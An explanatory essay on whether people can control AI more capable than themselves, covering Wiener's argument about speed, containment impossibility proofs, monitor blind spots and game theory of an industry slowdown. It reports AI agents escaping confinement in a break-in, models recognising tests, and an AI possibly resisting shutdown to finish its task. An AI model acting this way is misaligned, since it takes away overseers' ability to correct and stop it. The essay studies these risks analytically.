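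Psychologists have tried to measure collective intelligence directly. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 699 people in groups of two to five a range of tasks, including solving visual puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained more than 40% of the variation in performance. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of the group's members or the intelligence of its smartest member. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they shared the talking more evenly.

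Later researchers disputed this. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from several such studies and concluded that a general factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three new studies in *Smart groups of smart people* and found that members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while taking turns to speak made no difference. Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, then combined 22 studies with 5,279 participants in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill did.

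It is still unclear how much a small group's success depends on clever members. The argument about aircraft doesn't require an answer, because a few people solving puzzles for an afternoon are a poor model of an aviation regulator. An institution can keep written records for decades and employ thousands of specialists who never meet. It can also fail to use what its members know, as MIT did before the Apollo 11 alarms.

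### When errors are hard to learn from

Learning from errors is slow. By the airline figures, the risk halved about every nine years. Aircraft stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash can protect thousands of later flights on the same type of aircraft. But AI companies replace their models within months. By the time investigators have explained one model's failure, the company may already be releasing a new one with different abilities and perhaps different faults.

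A record of errors also helps only if somebody acts on it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second crash in March 2019 killed 157. The agency had not fully understood the system that caused both crashes and had relied on Boeing for much of the safety work, much as AI regulators depend on developers.

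Testing can't remove the need to learn from real use. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a system with that rate would still have a 5% chance of passing them all. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. If 700 million people used the system once a week, it could fail 700,000 times a week. Most chatbot failures are trivial, but if even one in a million were catastrophic, there could be a catastrophic failure about every ten days. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as in tests, and an AI model may not.

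The argument from collective intelligence is weakest where a single error would be too large to recover from. Investigators can study a plane crash because the rest of the world is unharmed. They could not do the same after an engineered pandemic that killed most people, or after the permanent loss of control over an AI system more capable than its overseers. For dangers like these, a society has to rely on foresight, which people are bad at, or find ways to make the errors smaller.

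A developer can limit the harm from some errors by releasing a model to a few thousand users before millions, much as drug companies enlarge their trials in stages. But a staged release doesn't help when the harm starts inside the company, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in.

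## Whether a less intelligent party can control a more intelligent one

People often control experts who know more than they do, because they can check the results, limit the damage and dismiss the expert. These conditions hold only partly for AI. Mathematical arguments that control is impossible rule out much less than they seem to. In practice, though, a machine can act faster than people can judge what it is doing.

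### Wiener's argument about speed

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the common belief that a machine must stay under human control because people made it. Some programs that learned to play draughts (checkers) could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training.

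Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but he worried that they would understand it too late. People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, which takes time. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. If a machine handles information faster than its users can, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In another of his examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

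As Wiener pointed out, a machine doesn't have to be more intelligent than its users to escape their control. It can also act too fast for them to intervene. If a machine can do damage in a minute and its supervisor needs an hour to read a report, even a brilliant supervisor will be too late to prevent the damage.

Suppose an AI agent acts every five seconds and a person needs two minutes to judge each action. The person can review only one action in 24, and would probably miss a single disastrous one. But if the agent has to wait for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, and those are one in 100, the person gets a request about every eight minutes and can easily keep up. This works only if something reliably identifies those actions.

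In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that "if the man isn't smarter than the machine, then it's just too bad", but he called that outcome suicide rather than assassination. He thought the main danger was intellectual laziness, because people might leave decisions to machines to avoid making them. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, quoted in The Marginalian (2019), he predicted an ever more demanding "struggle against the limitations of our intelligence".

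### The argument from prediction

In a November lecture reported in Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton compared people supervising a much smarter AI to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. He added that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. According to Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026), Hinton doesn't believe people can keep control of AI systems by "just outthinking them", so he wants developers to make AI care about people while people are still in charge.

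One way to turn this worry into an argument is to give it three premises:

1. To control something, people must be able to predict what it will do.
2. To predict what a mind will do, people must be at least as intelligent as it is.
3. AI will become more intelligent than people.

If all three are true, people will lose control. But control doesn't always require prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. A bank can't predict which clerk will steal, so it limits how much money any clerk can move and audits the accounts. These methods depend on noticing and correcting errors in time, so they don't resolve the problem of speed that Wiener raised.

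Some kinds of prediction don't require equal intelligence. In Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015), the AI researcher Nate Soares says that an AI able to predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. He concludes that it would have to reason about them in abstract terms, and people can do the same with AI. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's next move but can predict that it will move its bishops diagonally and that it will win. Hinton fears that the smarter side will win in the case of AI too. The prediction about bishops is reliable only because the program can't break the rules of chess, whereas the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face escaped the environment meant to confine them.

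The claim that AI will become more intelligent than people is harder to reject. The software developer Maciej Ceglowski explains the case for it in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), although the talk argues against fears of runaway AI. Someone who had seen only animals might think nothing could outrun a cheetah, but a motorcycle can. Similarly, minds much better than ours may be possible even though evolution didn't produce them.

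AI is already better than almost everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but METR found that models were still worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Intelligence is therefore not a single scale, and AI will not overtake people at everything at once. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that is far better than its supervisors at finding flaws in software may be able to escape from their computers even if it is worse than they are at philosophy.

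### Experts and the people they serve

Patients, company boards and elected governments all direct people who know more than they do. President Truman had seen combat only as the captain of an artillery battery, but in 1951 he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur for publicly opposing his policy on the Korean War. Truman could do this without being the better general because he had the legal authority to remove MacArthur and another general to replace him.

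Economists call this a *principal–agent problem*, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who may have different interests and usually knows more. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes the control of a superintelligent AI in the same terms. Wiener saw a warning in ancient Rome, where he supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent masters, though he gave no evidence.

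A patient who doubts a surgeon can get a second opinion. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad recommendations, both will miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they have the same blind spots. Different companies' AI models learn from much the same text by similar methods, so their errors probably overlap. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another. The monitor may therefore miss the same errors as the agent it checks.

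People can also run the same AI model thousands of times in invented situations and trace some of its internal steps, an advantage that no patient has over a surgeon. However, the AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models often identify a situation as a possible test, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

The power to dismiss an expert gives little control to someone who can't manage without that expert. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Likewise, a hospital that had replaced many of its staff with an AI model might not be able to cope without it. The model might also resist being switched off. Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026) reports Hinton's concern that an AI may try to survive so that it can complete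 its task.

Shared penalties are the condition AI meets least well. Pilots die in the same crashes as their passengers, and surgeons can lose their licences. An AI has no career or savings to lose. A court can fine the developer, which gives the company a reason to be careful but doesn't give the model one. Hinton's proposal to make AI care about people would reduce the need for penalties, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

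Patients who can't judge a surgeon's technique can still tell whether they recover, and a hospital can compare its surgeons' death rates. Whether people can check AI's results in a similar way depends on the task.

The comparison with experts shows that knowing less than someone doesn't by itself prevent you from controlling them, but it is less useful for judging a very large gap in general intelligence. A surgeon knows more than a patient about surgery but is just as easy to fool about other subjects, whereas an AI might eventually be ahead of people on almost every subject at once.

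### Checking and finding

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Splitting 8,051 into two smaller factors by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

The most impressive example came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person reading one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to read it.

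The communities could work so quickly because the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The kernel couldn't have found the proof, but its check doesn't depend on the prover's honesty. People still have to check that a proof is about the right statement and relies on no extra assumptions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that Lean's main library contains a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

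This kind of checking can directly help people control AI. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. People could ask an AI to write software that restricts other AI systems, and accept the software only if it comes with a proof that it enforces the restrictions they specified.

Most policy questions have no such checker. Suppose an AI recommends closing two small hospitals to shorten a city's waiting lists. Officials can check its arithmetic, but no program can prove that patients will travel to the remaining hospitals or that the plan is fair to people without cars. It could take years to find out whether waiting times fell, and even then nobody would know for certain what would have happened without the closures. Citizens may also disagree about how much extra travel a shorter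 wait is worth, even if they all accept the AI's forecasts.

An exact target doesn't help if it is the wrong one. Wiener warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. Ma recounts Hinton's example of an AI that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and decides to get rid of people. Hinton thinks a really smart AI would realise that nobody meant this, but an AI can understand what people want without caring about it.

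Officials can still make some policy questions easier to check. They can separate the calculations from the value judgments, or try a plan in one district first. But trials are slow, and some decisions, such as whether to go to war, can't be tested this way.

### The impossibility result

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligent AI. Their proof starts from the *halting problem*. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If such a tester existed, somebody could write a program that ran the tester on its own code and then did the opposite of what the tester predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

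The rest of the proof turns a test for harm into a test for halting:

1. Suppose a perfect harm tester exists, which can decide whether running any given program on any given input will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops. It therefore harms people if *T* stops and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
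4. The harm tester's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops.
5. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm tester.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent AI could run any program. Guaranteeing its safety would therefore require a test that works for every program.

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a test that works for every program, as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is obviously harmless. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

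Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They argue that existing methods of proving software correct work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that an AI this restricted couldn't help with problems like epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that solving real problems doesn't require arbitrary programs either. CSER is right about the logic, but the restriction could still make AI less useful, since today's agents are useful partly because they write and run their own code.

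A tester can also avoid the impossibility result by rejecting every program it can't prove safe. This would exclude many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. People also don't have to rely on tests alone. No general method can determine in advance whether any given program will stop, but anyone with access to the power supply can shut one off after ten minutes. That is enough unless the program does something irreversible before then. A bigger practical obstacle is that nobody has defined "harm people" precisely enough for a computer to check.

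Very good tests may not be enough either. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece by Tamlyn Hunt in Scientific American, argues that a superintelligent AI would exploit any hole in its controls, however small. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that safety measures are either good enough or not. Whether a small error rate is good enough depends on what causes the errors. A lock that fails at random once in a million times is excellent, but if it fails because of a flaw that a burglar knows about, it won't keep him out.

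### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a different limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used *variety* to mean the number of distinct possibilities. His law of requisite variety is, roughly, that a controller needs as many different responses as there are disturbances to deal with.

Suppose an AI agent can cause 100 different problems and its overseer has 20 responses, each of which fixes only one problem. At least 80 problems then have no fix. More generally, if different problems always lead to different outcomes under the same response, then

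number of outcomes ≥ number of problems ÷ number of responses

With 100 problems and 20 responses, the overseer can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below five. To guarantee one good outcome every time, the overseer needs 100 responses.

The law is about the number of responses, not the intelligence of whoever chooses them, so it doesn't prove that people can't control an AI that can think of more possibilities than they can. A thick emergency manual can supply many responses without being intelligent. The formula also doesn't apply when one response deals with many problems. Cutting the power, for instance, could stop all 100 kinds of misbehaviour.

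Overseers can also reduce the number of problems. An agent that can read files but not change or send them has fewer ways to cause trouble, but it is also less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same point about isolating a superintelligent AI completely. Ashby's law is therefore compatible with controlling a particular AI, but it implies that each new tool or permission may require overseers to prepare more responses.

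### Whether intelligence brings power

Some sceptics deny that a much more intelligent AI would be especially powerful. *Maciej Ceglowski's reassuring arguments* quotes several examples from a talk by Ceglowski. Stephen Hawking could not have got his cat into a carrier if it didn't want to go. Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s because the birds scattered. Ceglowski's roommate was the smartest person he had ever met, but spent his time smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft.

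The animal examples are funny but weak, because people get cats into carriers every day, and hunters killed tens of thousands of emus when the Australian authorities paid bounties after the soldiers failed. The roommate is a better example because it shows that intelligence and ambition are different. But developers deliberately train agents to pursue goals, so they would try to fix an AI as lazy as the roommate.

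Adam Elkus makes a more serious case in his 2023 New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid*. He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of *friction*, the many ways the world interferes with a plan. The greatest source of friction is other people. Vladimir Putin's plan to invade Ukraine went badly partly because his informants and officers told him what he wanted to hear. American health officials had enormous expertise but could not get much of the public to wear masks during the pandemic. An AI that tried to manipulate people would meet the same stubbornness, and some people would try to cheat it. Uber and Lyft drivers have already worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

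Elkus admits that these points don't decisively refute the stories of AI catastrophe. Friction can spoil a plan without making it harmless, as the war in Ukraine shows. It also affects the people trying to control AI, who depend on colleagues, companies and governments that may not cooperate. And an AI may be able to try many times. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed. Hinton makes a similar point in Egan's report, where he says that defenders have to stop every cyberattack because the attacker needs only one success.

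The sceptics are right that intelligence needs something to work with, such as money, computers, legal authority or people who will follow instructions. Controlling access to these is therefore a way to control an AI, even one smarter than its overseers. But people have good reasons to grant access, because an agent that can spend money and send messages is more useful than one that can't. Hinton expects that a much smarter AI would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". If people hand over control because it is convenient, the AI doesn't have to manipulate anyone, and the friction Elkus describes would offer little protection.

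## Whether the obstacle is intelligence or competition

In his Newsday article, Dobie blamed AI companies' failure to hold back on competition rather than a lack of intelligence, and the events of 2026 largely support him. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and the world may be no safer if they carry on. But competition can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held back for short periods without waiting for anyone else.

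### A game with two developers

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but if both are selfish, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios applied the term to AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything a developer cares about, including profit and its own safety. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

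| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B slows, A gets 6 by slowing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 3 by racing. A gains 2 by racing in either case, and so does B. Both race and get 3, although both could have had 6. Neither has misjudged the danger, because the payoff of 3 already includes it. Explaining the danger to them again would therefore not change their choice.

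An enforceable rule would. Suppose a government imposes a penalty worth *F* on any developer that races, and its inspectors catch a racing developer with probability *q*. Racing now costs *qF* on average, so both developers do better to slow down whenever

*qF* > 2

If inspectors always catch offenders, a penalty of 3 is enough. If they catch only half, the penalty must be more than 4. Selfish developers could sensibly ask for this rule, since it would raise each one's payoff from 3 to 6, and neither would face a penalty as long as both obeyed.

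The result also changes if racing alone becomes less attractive, perhaps because customers avoid a reckless company or its leaders conclude that they could lose control of their own model. If the payoff for racing alone falls from 8 to 5, A does best to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing gives A an average of 1 + 5*p* and racing gives 3 + 2*p*, so A should slow only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, because both developers want to cooperate but each needs to be fairly confident that the other will.

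Real companies face the choice repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible even with the original payoffs. Suppose each developer slows until the other races, and then races forever. A developer that cheats by racing first gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round, so cheating brings no net gain on average if there is always at least a 40% chance of another round. But a developer that expected a decisive lead, for instance from a model that could build its own successors, might not expect another round. The threat of retaliation also fails if nobody notices the cheating.

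### The calls for a slowdown

Employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

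Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported the proposal as a company. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that such preparation has to come early, because companies and governments that wait for an emergency may be unable to coordinate at all.

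In September, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also warned that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law, for example, can forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

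He then proposed legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. The government could block training runs it judged too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In terms of the game, evaluators would make it easier to catch a company that races, and blocking its training runs would be a severe penalty. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

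Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own plan the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The plan depends on trust because, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Constantin also notes that they do not say where the first limit should be.

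### The dispute over perplexity

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring AI's progress by *perplexity*, which describes how badly a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(*P*), where *P* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

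Pachocki had proposed the measure in November. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him predicting new transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would promise not to cross a limit based on perplexity "and other measurements" until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. Such a limit has an advantage over a training-compute threshold because perplexity falls when a developer finds a more efficient method and trains a better model with the same computing power.

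Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, publishes Anthropic's own figures and offers to work on shared measures. But he has three objections to using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

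Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but much of a model's skill at programming and science comes later, from reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and put all its effort into reinforcement learning. The model would become more capable while its official loss stayed the same.

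Davidmanheim raises a simpler problem: companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one company splits the words into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, so the second model looks much better. The companies could solve this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but that would not address Kaplan's objections. His warning about reinforcement learning is the most serious, since a bad limit could change how companies train models without slowing them down.

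### What the companies did alone

In the second half of 2026, two companies slowed down without their rivals doing the same, which the prisoner's dilemma implies no company will do.

| Company | Action | Length | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pause announced on 18 August | Two weeks | Some reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI | Pause from 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
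| Anthropic | Delay announced on 30 November | At least six weeks | First stage of training for its next model |
| Anthropic | Waiting period announced on 30 November | 14 days for each new frontier model | Using the new model to improve later ones |

OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for its August decision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also cited early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. The September pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, one of the controls it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

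OpenAI stayed in the market despite both pauses. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had launched Astra by 11 September, and that demand was so heavy it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Altman had told staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival companies.

The pauses prove that a company can stop alone, at least briefly, but they are weaker evidence that it will make a large sacrifice. At the current rate METR measures, the time horizon grows by about 9% in two weeks, so a rival that kept going would have gained little. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because another escape could have brought lawsuits and new regulation.

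Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of restraint, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. He considers it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The horizon would grow by about 30% in six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

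The waiting period shows how competition limits what a company will do alone. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but his own company adopted one of 14. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals, although Amodei calls the 14 days experimental and says they may increase. If a company built a frontier model every four months, and each model did all the work of improving the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12% and a 75-day wait by about 62%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

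Amodei also believes that competition can reward caution. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, some safety measures benefit the companies that adopt them, and the competition is not a prisoner's dilemma. But this is his account of his own company, and it is more plausible for practices that are easy to adopt than for a delay of several months.

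### Objections to slowing down

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable because a $20 million audit is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up, and a limit on progress protects whoever is ahead.

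Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related criticism, though he wants more regulation and doesn't want the industry to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

But a company's self-interest doesn't make its proposal wrong. The penalty in the two-developer game benefits both companies and could also make everyone else safer. A more useful test is whom a rule covers and who controls the inspectors. A law that applies only to very expensive models, for instance, spares most start-ups. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, which someone trying to weaken regulation would be unlikely to request.

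Verifying a slowdown is harder than announcing one, because the facts that would reassure a rival can also help it catch up. Anthropic's reason for the redactions in METR's November report was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers" (quoted in METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). OpenAI faced the same problem with its perplexity figures, which Pachocki admits give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

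Evaluators inside a company can partly solve this, because they can see the evidence without publishing it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic also proposes three public measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of a company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The last would help reveal whether a company that had promised to slow down was still using most of its chips for training. Verification is much harder between hostile countries. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

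A slowdown also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, each month of delay would mean about 50,000 more deaths. But with about 8 billion people alive, a month's delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 1 in 160,000.

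That calculation strongly favors delay, but it assumes that delay reduces the risk. If developers learned nothing during the month, or a more reckless rival took the lead, the risk could stay the same or rise. The strength of the case for slowing down therefore depends on what people do with the time.

### The United States and China

The same game applies to countries. An American law can slow American companies but not Chinese ones, and President Trump has resisted a slowdown for this reason. Amodei also fears that authoritarian states will build the most powerful AI first, so he wants to seek an agreement with China while keeping American export controls on advanced chips. The controls could give the United States enough of a lead to slow down safely. But they may also make an agreement harder to reach, because China has little reason to accept one that would preserve its disadvantage.

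Chinese official statements in November 2026 showed some concern about AI's dangers. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*.

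A suspicious American official could see the warning as an attempt to make the United States slow down first, since faster legislation doesn't commit China to building AI more slowly. But *Qiushi* is written mainly for party members, so it would be an odd place for a message meant only to deceive foreigners. If both governments fear losing control of their own systems, they are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, and small confidence-building measures become more valuable. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

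### Is failure to coordinate a failure of intelligence?

One view is that the obstacle is competition, not a lack of intelligence. In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers understand the danger, reason correctly and still get 3 instead of 6. Smarter developers would do no better, because they would face the same payoffs. Amodei can describe the catastrophe he fears and say how long companies should wait, but he can't make his rivals wait too. On this view, more research into the risks of AI would mostly confirm what the companies already know, so people should focus on changing the incentives through penalties, inspectors and a regulator with the power to stop a training run.

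The other answer is yes, because intelligent people can change the rules they compete under. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom describes fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who used to fight over the best places to fish. They worked out a system of drawing lots for places each September and moving along by one place each day, so everybody got a turn at the good ones. Cheating was hard because the person whose turn it was would be there to object. The fishers solved a problem of incentives by understanding it, though this took more than ten years of trial and error.

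Experiments also link intelligence to cooperation. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, grouped people by their scores on an intelligence test and had them play repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The higher-scoring groups cooperated much more in the long run. The difference was large when players had to give up a quick gain to avoid a later loss, as a company does when it delays a model. But these players could see what their partners had done in each round, while AI companies often can't see what their competitors have done.

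Understanding AI better can change the payoffs too. A company that learns it could lose control of its own model has less to gain from racing alone. If its rivals learn the same thing, a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt, in which each company does best by cooperating as long as the others do. People who accept this diagnosis will want more safety research, shared measurements and independent evaluators, so that companies and governments can see the danger and what their rivals are doing about it.

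Among American AI companies, incentives now seem to be the larger obstacle. Their leaders have already described the danger and asked for common rules, so another report on the risks would probably do less than a law imposing a waiting period on all of them. Understanding matters more between the United States and China, because no higher authority can penalize either of them. Each would need good evidence that the other was slowing down, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to provide it.
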